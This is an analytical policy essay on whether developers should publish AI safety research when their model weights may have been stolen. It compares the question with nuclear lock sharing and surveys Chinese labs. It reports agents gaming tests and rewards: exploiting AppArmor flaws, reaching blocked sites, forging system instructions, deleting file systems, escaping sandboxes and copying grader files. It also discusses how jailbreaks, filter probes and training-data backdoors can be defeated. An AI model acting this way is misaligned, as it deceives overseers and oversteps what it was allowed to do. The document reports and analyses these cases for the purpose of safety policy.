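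The principle fits the filters on the developer's own service fairly well. The trained classifier and the score at which it blocks an answer are like a key, since the developer can keep them secret and change them while everyone knows the general design. But an attacker who knows how the developer trained the classifier has a better idea of which requests it gets wrong. Knowing how a good cipher works doesn't make its key much easier to find, because there are still far too many keys to try. Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defence is perfectly robust and that attackers usually find new methods. Replacing a classifier is also slower than replacing a key. Anthropic published its second system a year after its first.

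Refusals and gaps in knowledge left by filtering the training data don't depend on a secret key. They work entirely through the weights, so a thief who has the weights can remove them. Neither keeping the methods secret nor publishing them protects these safeguards, because whoever holds the weights can retrain the model. The text removed from the training data is secret, but it doesn't work as a key because an attacker can replace it with similar text from elsewhere.

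Cryptographers also prefer open designs because critics find flaws that the designers can then fix. In a July letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a similar argument for open-weight models, saying that openness lets people discover and repair vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replied that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". If a developer's model has been stolen, critics of a published filter help the developer improve its own service, but they improve the thief's copy only if the thief is running the filter and installs the repair.

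### Using the stolen copy against the original service

A rival that tests its stolen copy may find ways past the refusals that also work on the developer's service, because both run the same model. Publishing details of the refusals adds little to this danger, since the rival can already study them directly.

Publication tells a thief more about the filters, because a thief can't learn anything about them from the weights alone. The probe is the most exposed part. Anthropic argues that it is hard to fool because attackers can shape a model's output much more easily than its internal activations. That argument is weaker against a thief, who can see the activations and learn from the publication roughly how Anthropic uses them. The testers in the bounty programme attacked by sending requests, as a customer would, so their results don't show how the system would hold up against someone with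 the weights. The thief would still have to get past the larger classifier, which isn't in the stolen file. A developer that assumes its weights have been stolen should rely less on the probe, or retrain it whenever it releases a new model.

The thief may have little reason to attack, however. If it wants forbidden answers from the stolen model, it can remove the refusals from its own copy. It needs the developer's service mainly to reach models trained after the theft, which may respond differently, or to collect answers for distillation. Criminals without a copy have a stronger motive to get past the filters, and the thief would cause more trouble by selling or giving them its findings than by keeping the findings to itself.

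### Publishing everything, some of it, or later

In software, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately and agrees to wait, often for 90 days, before publishing. The delay gives the maker time to release a fix, and the deadline stops the maker from ignoring the problem. AI researchers have begun to do the same. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an attack on deployed safeguards. The researchers told the affected companies at least six weeks before publishing the paper, and withheld the code and significant details.

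Delaying publication protects the developer's own service, because the developer can fix the flaw before anyone else learns of it. Cunningham and colleagues in effect did this when they described two general weaknesses of the old filters alongside the system that replaced them. A stolen copy never gets the fix, however long the developer waits. If a competitor sells the copy under another name, its customers could use a published jailbreak on it for years after the developer had fixed the original. Leaving out the jailbreak's working details protects against this.

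The developer can't safely warn the thief in private either, because it may not know who the thief is. Private warnings sometimes fail even between legitimate companies. Mindgard told CBS News that it alerted Moonshot to a jailbreak of one of Moonshot's Kimi models and heard nothing back.

One clear advantage of publishing everything is that outsiders can check the claims. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of jailbreak defences that developers use together, came with its code, safeguard settings and attack prompts, on the grounds that nobody could reproduce or audit the results without them. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures in the same way. A developer could get some of that benefit by letting a few trusted testers see the full system.

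No study has compared these approaches for stolen models, so the following division is a judgment.

| Safeguard | Publish straight away | Publish once the developer's own service is fixed | Keep private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous training data | The method, its cost and the test results | Subjects that the filter missed, in general terms | The removed text |
| Refusals | A warning that ordinary retraining can weaken them, and harmless tests for checking | General types of weakness that testers found | Working jailbreaks |
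| Filters on requests and answers | The overall design, error rates and computing cost | Weaknesses of a system that the developer has replaced | The current classifier, its blocking score and the details of its probe |
| Account monitoring | The kinds of misuse found and the number of accounts banned | Warning signs that attackers have already learned to avoid | Current warning signs, except to trusted companies |

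Keeping Anthropic's exact filter settings private hinders someone attacking its service more than it hinders a well-meaning holder of the weights. A rival building its own filter has to choose a blocking score that suits its customers and retrain any probe for each model it runs, so Anthropic's settings would be of little use to it.

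## How safety knowledge reaches a rival

A rival may be unable to make a safety method work even after its developer publishes it. Engineers can follow some methods from a short description, but others depend on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by working together and rarely write down. The United States faced this problem with nuclear weapons. It considered four times whether to help another nuclear power prevent accidental or unauthorised use of its weapons, and it went ahead twice. *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, compares the four cases using archives and 20 interviews.

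### Four decisions about nuclear locks

The earliest permissive action links (PALs) worked much like combination locks, since nobody could arm the nuclear weapon without entering the right code. Between 1961 and 1963, Americans told the Soviet Union about them through a public speech, academics and government officials. An engineer who understood the idea could design such a lock without seeing an American one. Sharing the idea therefore took very little trust, so it was possible even in the years of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis, when the two governments hardly trusted each other.

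By the 1990s American locks were far more complicated. Designers had built them into the warhead's electronics so that a thief could not simply cut them out. Explaining such a lock means discussing how the warhead works, and fitting one to a foreign weapon means learning how that weapon works too. The United States did not give these locks to China between 1990 and 1999, although China was "eager to learn" about nuclear safety and security, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), by a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. American and Chinese weapons scientists did begin meeting in 1994 to work on storing and monitoring nuclear material. The meetings ended in 1999, the year a congressional committee publicly accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

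Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in 1998, and American officials worried that extremists might get hold of one. Between 1998 and 2003 the United States considered giving Pakistan complex locks for its weapons but again did not. According to RAND, one reason was the fear that Pakistan might keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness once it had better control over them, an effect called risk compensation.

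Between 1994 and 2005, American engineers worked with engineers from Russia's weapons laboratories and shared complex methods for keeping warheads safe and secure. The two sides agreed in advance what they could discuss, and mostly exchanged procedures and general techniques rather than weapon designs.

### Complexity and trust

Ding explains these outcomes by the complexity of the technology and the trust between the engineers. Engineers can share a simple idea by publishing it, because the people who receive it can work out the rest. To share a complex one, engineers from both countries must work together long enough to pass on what their documents leave out. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), summarising Ding, notes that each side then risks exposing sensitive information, so the exchange needs a high degree of trust.

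The cases don't fit a pattern of countries helping their friends and refusing their enemies. The United States told the Soviet Union about its nuclear weapon locks at one of the worst moments of the Cold War, but withheld them from Pakistan while the two countries were working together against al-Qaeda.

Four cases can't prove Ding's explanation, though, because they differ in other ways. Russia was short of money in the 1990s, and the United States badly wanted to stop Russian warheads from going missing. Pakistan had built its weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made helping it legally awkward. The Soviet Union might also have thought of combination locks by itself, in which case the American speech had less effect than it seems.

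Satellite communications offer some evidence that general instruction is not enough to pass on complex technical knowledge. In 1964 the United States and its allies founded INTELSAT, a consortium that ran a shared satellite network. American and British engineers used workshops and training sessions to teach other countries to build ground stations. As the stations became more complex, the engineers also had to work through each operator's particular problems.

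Trust between engineers also takes years to build and can lapse. RAND attributes the failures with China and Pakistan partly to a lack of earlier contact, even though other circumstances tended to favour sharing. The United States and China opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. Strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. Experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026, in an unofficial dialogue that NTI helps run.

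A developer that suspects theft would find it very hard to do what the Americans did with Russia, because it would have to build trust with the people it suspects of robbing it. The exchange with China ended amid an accusation of theft.

### Picking the lock and hiding a backdoor

The Americans feared that sharing complex locks would teach a rival how to pick American ones. The countries that might have received the locks feared that they would contain a backdoor, a secret way for the United States to disable their weapons.

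A developer considering whether to publish details of its filters has the same fear as the American officials, because a rival could use those details to attack the developer's own service. This fear doesn't apply to every safety method. For example, telling a rival that the model it stole sometimes works around security settings doesn't make the developer's servers less secure.

A rival running a stolen model has more reason than most to worry about backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as an odd phrase, that makes an AI model misbehave, and someone can plant one by adding doctored examples to the training data. If the developer suspects the theft and publishes a repair for that model, the rival may wonder whether the repair plants a backdoor. A hostile developer might want the rival to have this doubt, because doubt alone could stop the rival from fixing the fault.

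The form in which a developer publishes a safety method affects how far a suspicious rival can trust it. A written description is the easiest to trust, because the rival writes its own code and collects its own data. Published code takes more checking. A ready-made dataset or trained model is the hardest to check, since a trigger may be hidden among millions of ordinary examples or in the weights. The developer can make the method more credible by using it in its own products and letting outsiders inspect it. Bucknall and colleagues similarly suggest that tools for checking whether countries are keeping an agreement be developed openly, with rewards for people who find hidden flaws.

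A rival's engineers would have good reason to test any safety tool that an American company offered them, because they know the history of encryption. Many cryptographers studied the Advanced Encryption Standard in public before its adoption, and banks now use it to protect most of the world's financial transactions. But intelligence agencies have also subverted the process by which an international body sets encryption standards.

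### Which AI methods are like the simple lock

A warning about a fault is the closest parallel to the early PAL. A rival that reads the warning can run a few tests to see whether its copy of the model has the same fault, without knowing how the developer found it.

Some protective measures are nearly as simple. An engineer can immediately understand why a second model should check an agent's actions before they take effect, or why an agent should lose internet access during a test. Implementing either measure then takes ordinary software work. The rival may do that work badly, as OpenAI did when its models escaped a test environment, but a paper can explain the aim and describe common mistakes.

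RLHF (training a model on people's preferences) falls in between. Its main formula fits on one line, but the results depend on many choices the formula leaves open, such as which people compare the answers, what instructions they receive, how much the scores affect the model and when to stop. If training goes on too long, the model may find answers that score well but that people would dislike. Someone with only the formula may notice this too late because they haven't learned the early signs from experience.

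Aligning a very large model from scratch is probably closest to the complex lock. It involves many training stages, and a change in one can undo what another achieved. No single method solves the problem, so staff combine several, partly by judgment. A rival might read every paper a developer has published about its methods and still not know what order to use them in, or which ones the developer tried and dropped.

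Simple knowledge can also be dangerous, since an instruction as short as "think step by step" can make a model more capable. Ding's theory helps a developer judge whether a method will reach the rival, but not whether it should. An idea that is easy to describe and makes models much more capable needs more caution than one the rival would struggle to reproduce.

### What papers and code leave out

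Developers deliberately leave out some details, as Anthropic did with its filter design. A rival can at least see that something is missing and try to replace it.

Other details go unpublished because nobody thinks to record them. Researchers usually describe the version of a method that worked and say little about the failures, though knowing about them would save a reader months. A rival adapting a published method to a different model may need many attempts, without knowing which changes are likely to help.

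Published methods may also behave differently on the model a rival wants to fix, because researchers often test on small models, which cost less to train. A rival with a stolen leading model must then guess how to adjust the method for a model many times larger. The developer's engineers might have made the same adjustment repeatedly and could explain it in an afternoon.

AI researchers can release code that runs a whole safety method, including settings they would never have thought to mention in a paper, so code conveys much more than a description. Nuclear engineers had nothing quite like it, since they could not send the Soviet Union a file that installed a lock on a Soviet warhead. AI researchers can therefore probably share more of their safety knowledge by publishing it than the nuclear cases suggest, although code doesn't include the judgment to tell a real improvement from a false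 one.

A thief with a capable model can also use the stolen copy to run research agents like Chen and colleagues'. The agents could reproduce a published fix, try variations and explain the errors, doing some of the work of a visiting engineer. Chen and colleagues worked mostly with small models and short training runs, so their study doesn't show that agents can replace the experience needed for a full-size model. But it suggests that rivals may be able to learn the complex methods of 2026 from published papers within a few years.

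A developer could narrow the gap further by demonstrating each fix on an open-weight model. Anyone could then run the published code and check that it reproduces the published result before trying it on another model. An engineer who got stuck could ask about the open-weight model on a public forum, under any name, and apply the answer to the stolen model.

### Publication, companies and governments

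Publishing a safety finding lets a developer reach whoever has its stolen weights, including a thief it has never suspected. The thief can use the finding without being accused or having to confess. Likewise, the Soviet Union could take up the idea of a lock from the American speech without admitting that its own weapons lacked one. American export rules also generally don't restrict research that is already public, whereas private help to a Chinese company might well need a government licence.

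Published safety research conveys little tacit knowledge, and the developer can't choose who reads it. Criminals may read a finding intended for a rival laboratory. A rival that stole the weights can't ask about its real problem without revealing the theft, and the developer seldom finds out whether anyone used the advice.

Companies can share more in private, where their engineers can answer questions, look at each other's results and keep dangerous details from the public. American developers already have agreements to exchange some information about threats. A company that stole a model can hardly join such an exchange honestly, because it would have to describe the model it wants to repair. The developer might write to a company it suspects, but that company could ignore the letter, especially since a reply could be used as evidence in court.

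Tacit knowledge moves between companies without any agreement when people change jobs. Bucknall and colleagues point to Microsoft Research Asia, the laboratory that Microsoft opened in China in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team at the laboratory introduced residual networks, a design that made very deep networks much easier to train. Researchers in the United States and China also write more papers together than researchers in any other two countries, including papers on AI safety, though most American work on safety has no foreign co-author. These contacts could help a Chinese university use a published method, but they would help a secret military project less because its staff are less likely to write papers with Americans.

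Governments can speak to each other with more authority than companies can, and can pass a warning to an organisation that a foreign company could not reach. An official could also describe the fault without alleging a theft. But the receiving government may not know which of its companies holds the copy, or may have stolen the weights itself and deny it. A message about a particular American model would also give clues to what American intelligence agencies know. A public report reveals less, because developers publish such reports for their customers anyway.

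| Channel | Can it reach a thief nobody has identified? | How much know-how can it carry? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Yes, without an accusation or a confession | A written idea, and much more if the developer adds code | Everyone else can read it too |
| Private exchange between companies | Only if the thief happens to belong to the exchange | A great deal, because engineers can ask questions | The thief would have to hide what it is really asking about |
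| Contact between governments | Possibly, if the other government passes the message on | Little from diplomats, more if they arrange meetings of engineers | Slow to build, and easily broken off in a dispute |

The earlier worked example gave the rival's staff an 80% chance of being able to apply a published fix, which is plausible for a simple method. If the method is complex and the staff have only a paper to go on, the chance might be 20%. The chance of adoption would then fall from about 30% to 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.7, or roughly 8%. With the other invented numbers unchanged, publishing would remove about 0.04 points of risk even if the rival were certain to be running the model. That is less than the 0.05 points of harm from publishing.

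Suppose direct help from the developer's engineers would restore the 80%. Offering it would then beat publication only if the thief were more than 25% likely to accept, because 20% is a quarter of 80%. A thief that has to reveal itself first is surely less likely than that to accept. For a complex method, the developer may therefore do best to publish the part that works without help, such as a warning and a test for the fault, or to improve the code until fewer readers need help.

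### Four areas where rivals could cooperate

Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of technical AI safety in which governments might cooperate. They asked whether work in each area could advance AI capabilities worldwide, help the rival more than the leader, expose national secrets or give a partner a chance to do harm. They judged verification and shared protocols less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations, but did not rank the areas within each pair.

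| Area | Their judgment | Reasons for it | Risks that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to check claims about an AI system or data centre | Less challenging | Confirming a claim, such as how much computing a training run used, seldom helps anyone build a better model | Inspectors may see sensitive equipment, and a hidden backdoor could let a country fake compliance |
| Protocols: agreed procedures, such as how to report incidents | Less challenging | They mostly write down what everyone already knows, and nobody needs access to a partner's models | A country may push for standards that favour its own companies |
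| Infrastructure: shared computers and research software | More challenging | The same tools can serve capability research, and a partner could tamper with them | Much of the software is already public, so sharing more may add little |
| Evaluations: tests of what a model can do | More challenging | Some tests use techniques that draw out a model's full abilities, and tests of hacking may need secret information | Tests for false or biased answers avoid most of these problems |

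They do not conclude that governments should avoid the second pair, and they recommend choosing less sensitive subjects within it.

Bucknall and colleagues rank areas of cooperation by risk and leave out the benefits, so a developer can't use their ranking as a list of what to share. Neither of the two areas they rank as safer would repair a fault in a stolen model. Verification might even deter a thief, since methods for checking which data a model was trained on could reveal where the model came from. Under Ding's theory, verification also looks harder than Bucknall and colleagues suggest, because inspecting a rival's data centre is complex and brings engineers close to each other's secrets. The nuclear exchanges with China and Pakistan failed to develop under those conditions.

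Protocols fit Ding's account better, because a procedure is simple to describe and easy to publish. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of common standards for protecting weights. Companies would keep their own defences secret but agree on general requirements and on ways for outsiders to confirm that they are met. Such standards may be the closest AI equivalent of the PAL, since both are meant to keep something dangerous out of the wrong hands. They would be useful even after a theft, because a laboratory that guards a stolen model well is less likely to lose it to a criminal group, and learning to guard the weights doesn't make the model more capable.

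RAND makes a similar case for non-technical subjects and adds that the United States could learn from China, whose three existing sets of AI rules all require some form of incident reporting. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a workshop proceedings, was more optimistic about technical work. It treated safety and performance as separate streams of research, so that rivals could share safety research and withhold performance research. The history of RLHF makes that separation hard to accept as a general rule, though it may hold for a narrow subject such as labeling AI-generated images.

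### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held a government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. A new round began in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges during trade talks. Days later Donald Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The leaders also agreed on a channel for AI incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

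In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, explained what the talks were for. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said they were setting up a direct channel so that either could quickly warn the other of a serious incident. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gave a similar account and said the two sides would take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, where Trump was about to meet Xi.

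Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that both leaders wanted people involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes well beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but its standing is unclear. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. The Chinese version was more general, with Xi calling for the countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

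Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "reasonable regulations" but also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said that American laboratories had to stay ahead. Two governments competing this hard can still agree on an incident channel, as the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements on other matters, but their rivalry makes it difficult for engineers to work together as closely as complex methods require.

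So far the two governments have mostly agreed on things that are easy to state, such as a rule that a person must approve an attack and a promise to call when something goes wrong. Advice on when to test a model and who should see the results is also a protocol, but advice on getting a model to show its full hacking ability belongs to the riskier part of evaluations. None of the November reports describes the two countries' technical staff exchanging either kind of advice.

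Theft would also make a formal pact harder to arrange. *The IAEA Solution* concludes that when the prize for winning is large, a pact in which the leader shares discoveries can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. If the rival has stolen weights, the gap may be too small. The pact would not need perfect monitoring, which helps when neither side can see inside the other's laboratories, but the leader would have to judge how far ahead it was without knowing what the rival had taken.

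An incident channel could be more useful than publication while an accident is under way. If a stolen model broke out of a Chinese laboratory and began attacking computers elsewhere, Chinese officials could report what it was doing without saying where the model came from. American officials could pass the description to developers, and the one that recognised its own model could reply within hours with what it knew about stopping the attacks. The developer could not have published that advice beforehand without telling everyone how its model behaves when it escapes.

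## Whether rival developers use the safety research that is published

The worked example used an invented 30% chance that a rival would adopt a published fix. The best evidence about the real chance comes from Chinese developers, who can read published Western safety research and who describe their own models in technical reports. They trained these models themselves, so this is only indirect evidence of how a thief, who knows less about its copy, would respond to outside advice.

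Technical reports are also an imperfect record, because a company can use a method without mentioning it or cite a paper without using it.

### What DeepSeek describes

DeepSeek's engineers closely follow Western work that makes models more capable. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model launched in September, describes training on worked examples, then reinforcement learning, then distillation from more than 40 other models. For the distillation step, it cites a 2025 post by Thinking Machines Lab, an American company. DeepSeek also trained the model to work inside several versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Training on examples and then with rewards resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but the rewards in the report depend on whether the model completes a task rather than on which answer people prefer.

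DeepSeek's report has no section on safety. Its discussion of limitations covers whether the new memory-saving design might fail on unusual inputs and how far the model trails the best American ones on hard problems. DeepSeek claims the best hacking scores of any open model, and its only comment on the danger is to encourage responsible use, such as finding and repairing flaws.

The report does, however, describe cheating in detail. DeepSeek says that during training it frequently saw agents attempt reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task without doing what the task's designers wanted. Some exploited recently disclosed flaws in the Linux operating system, including one in AppArmor, a security module that restricts what programs can do. Others got answers from a service that stores copies of software packages. Agents also deleted essential files and sometimes the whole file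 system.

DeepSeek responded by having one AI agent inspect each new training task for ways to cheat and another repair the task. The company confines each agent with a separate AppArmor profile and limits the agent's network traffic. If an agent crashes its environment, the training system counts the attempt as a failure. When testing the finished model, DeepSeek also cut off internet access and deleted project histories and temporary files that might contain the solution. The model still looked for shortcuts, and in one hacking test it took apart core packages of the Ubuntu operating system to find vulnerabilities.

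Most of these measures restrict what an agent can reach. The report describes no training to stop the model from taking an answer when nothing is blocking it. A companion paper on the system in which the agents run, *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others that listed reward hacking among the field's main problems, so DeepSeek knows at least some Western safety research. The experiments in the DSec paper measure speed, memory and disk use. They leave out the part of the system that sets network rules for each task, so outsiders cannot tell how well the confinement works.

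DeepSeek has good reason to start with confinement, because an agent that cheats spoils the training and one that deletes the file system stops it. Confinement also doesn't use up scarce AI chips, because the isolated environments run outside the pool that DeepSeek uses for training. A thief would have the same reasons to confine a stolen model.

A Chinese laboratory already knows that models cheat, so a general warning is less valuable to it. The laboratory would still learn something new from a warning about the particular tricks that one stolen model uses.

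### What the other companies disclose

Writing in the newsletter *AI Under Heaven* in October, Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, compared Chinese companies' 2026 papers. He wanted to know whether the public would find out if a Chinese company's agents did what OpenAI's did to Hugging Face. He found that all the companies were struggling with reward hacking but differed widely in how much they said about it.

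| Company | What it has disclosed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Agents reached the code-sharing site GitHub after the company had denied them access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems | Any section on safety in its September report |
| Alibaba | Its Qwen3.8 model tried to leave its test environment to get answers, as did a competitor's model | Whether the attempts succeeded |
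| Z.AI and Xiaomi | Agents used the network access they had been given to look for answers elsewhere | Z.AI took down its public list of vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had identified |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems in early testing, because more capable agents "explore more aggressively" | The model's tendency to leave its test environment in search of answers |
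| MiniMax | Its models cheated when writing mathematical proofs and in training for realistic conversation | Whether they also tried to leave their test environments |

None of the papers describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or attacking another organisation's systems. Colville warns against relying on the absence of such reports. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. American companies have no general duty to tell the public either, though Hugging Face disclosed the OpenAI attack before OpenAI did. In China the victim would also report to the authorities, so victims are a less reliable source of public disclosure there. Z.AI now says it will publish new vulnerabilities through state databases.

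Alibaba's researchers have engaged most directly with the theory. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the company's Qwen team, is about how to reward programming agents reliably, and it cites *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a Western paper that formally defines the term. According to Colville, the Qwen team concluded that reward hacking is "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective", which is close to what Western safety researchers have argued for years. None of this shows that Alibaba trains its commercial models differently as a result.

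Alibaba has also built a filter like those Western companies put around their models. *The Forgotten Shield* (2026), a study of medical AI, describes Qwen3Guard, a family of models that label requests and answers as safe or unsafe. Alibaba trained them on 1.19 million labelled examples, and they work in Chinese, English and other languages. A rival that can build such a filter could put one around a stolen model.

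The reports on the Kimi and GLM models emphasize capability most. The abstracts of *Kimi K2* (2025) and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) are about capability, though a company would probably not describe its safety tests in an abstract. *GLM-5* (2026) introduces its evaluation as three sets of tests, none of them for safety: public benchmarks of reasoning, programming and agent work; the company's own software engineering tasks; and tests of general ability in five everyday situations.

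### Whether the models behave differently

If Western developers had found good fixes for cheating and Chinese developers had ignored them, Chinese models should cheat more than Western ones. The evidence is mixed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in 89 programming tasks. With one version of the instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 5 of 87 completed runs and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 in 5 of 88. Another version told the models not to read an administrator's folder. GLM-5.2 ran the solution script in the folder without opening it, on the grounds that the instruction forbade only reading, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro copied a file that the grading program used. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published research in which every model it tested cheated at times, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026).

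In Alibaba's comparison of Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.AI, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its environment, which is evidence to the contrary. However, Alibaba competes with all three companies, and it counted attempts rather than successes.

Similar rates of cheating could mean that Chinese developers have adopted Western fixes, or that Western developers don't have good ones to share. OpenAI's agents got out through an internal package manager, and DeepSeek's agents used a package service to get answers. When companies in both countries have the same weak point, a published account by either would help the other, even if neither can stop its agents from trying to cheat.

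Reports of Kimi K3 escaping from a British test exaggerate what happened. Ding and Anderson wrote in Bloomberg that the model broke out of an AISI testing environment. Colville writes that an American start-up, Frontier Security, ran the test in a misconfigured environment that allowed access to selected websites, including GitHub, and that the model went straight there. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) also attributes the incident to a misconfiguration and records no harm. Kimi K3's behaviour was therefore similar to what Z.AI and Xiaomi have reported of their own agents.

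### Government tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of the 19 benchmarks. The gap in safeguards was much larger. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their work.

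By then Western researchers had published a great deal on training models to refuse harmful requests, and anyone could read it. DeepSeek either hadn't used this research or hadn't used it well enough for its model to withstand a common trick for getting around refusals.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. The first of the two main tests in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was ExploitBench. It consists of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and the model tries to turn each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. But it never managed to run its own code on the target, which the most capable models did on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

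The second test is a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 computers. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The network had no defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack.

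Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the separate safeguards around the American models to measure their full ability, so they did not compare how well the two countries' protections work. AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary and based their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

The evaluators published their finding about the safeguards on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the model's weights. The warning came from two governments and was about Moonshot's own product, but the company released the weights anyway.

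Chinese models' hacking scores have kept rising. On ExploitGym, another test of attack-writing, DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash scored 15.3%, up from 1.8% for its previous Flash model. That is level with GLM-5.3 and less than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's 33.7%. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in software vulnerability research, cites an October estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by six to seven months. If this is right, a safeguard that Chinese developers adopt a year late comes after their models have gained the ability it was meant to control.

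### Why adoption may lag

Unnamed industry observers cited in a Reuters report carried by CTV News say that many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training and concentrate on making their models more capable. Thorough testing also takes a lot of computing power. The simulated network attack allows a model up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so ten attempts at that one test could use a billion tokens.

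But a shortage of chips doesn't explain why companies would skip safety methods that take about 1% extra computing or less, such as filtering the training data or Anthropic's newer filters. The shortage matters more because it makes companies choose how to use their computing power. DeepSeek had enough to keep increasing its reinforcement learning for as long as its programming scores kept improving. A company in that position could find 1% for safety, but it would give up a little progress on the tests customers use to compare models.

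Commercial priorities probably explain more. Chinese models account for about 60% of the text that American companies process through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and low prices are a large part of their appeal. These customers notice when a model deletes their files, but not when it would also help a criminal. Z.AI has a longer-term reason to hurry, since Tang Jie, one of its leaders, has said the company is aiming for superintelligence and self-improving AI.

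Chinese rules have also directed safety work towards what models say. Models must pass government safety and content reviews before release, but the rules don't cover changes that people make afterwards. CAISI's 2025 tests found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did. A company that has to pass a content review will spend its safety budget on answers to users' questions, and the review is unlikely to catch an agent that quietly looks for the answer key in a test. Some of this work also helps against other dangers, because a filter like Qwen3Guard can look for bomb-making as well as forbidden political content. A thief running a stolen copy for its own staff would face no content review.

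### Why three companies reduced their models' hacking abilities

In November 2026 Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with weaker offensive hacking abilities and stronger defensive ones. Tencent reduced the offensive abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model. In August, Z.AI had instead reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before releasing the weights.

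If Chinese companies weakened their models because of published safety research, a rival is more likely to adopt a safeguard than the earlier evidence suggests. Their method sounds like the one in the research. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing material on cyberattacks from the training data was a good but imperfect way to make open-weight models less useful to criminals. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, used to work at OpenAI, so he may have brought relevant experience as well as knowledge of the papers. He said in Hong Kong that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would reach a point where they could do real harm.

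State pressure fits the timing better. In October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks or threaten military targets. The draft could also restrict overseas use of any language model that officials consider "world-leading". In early November the country's main economic planning body said it was speeding up new safety standards. The three companies' restrictions became public within weeks. Moonshot had known since July that Kimi K3 would help with attacks but released it anyway, and changed course only after officials became involved.

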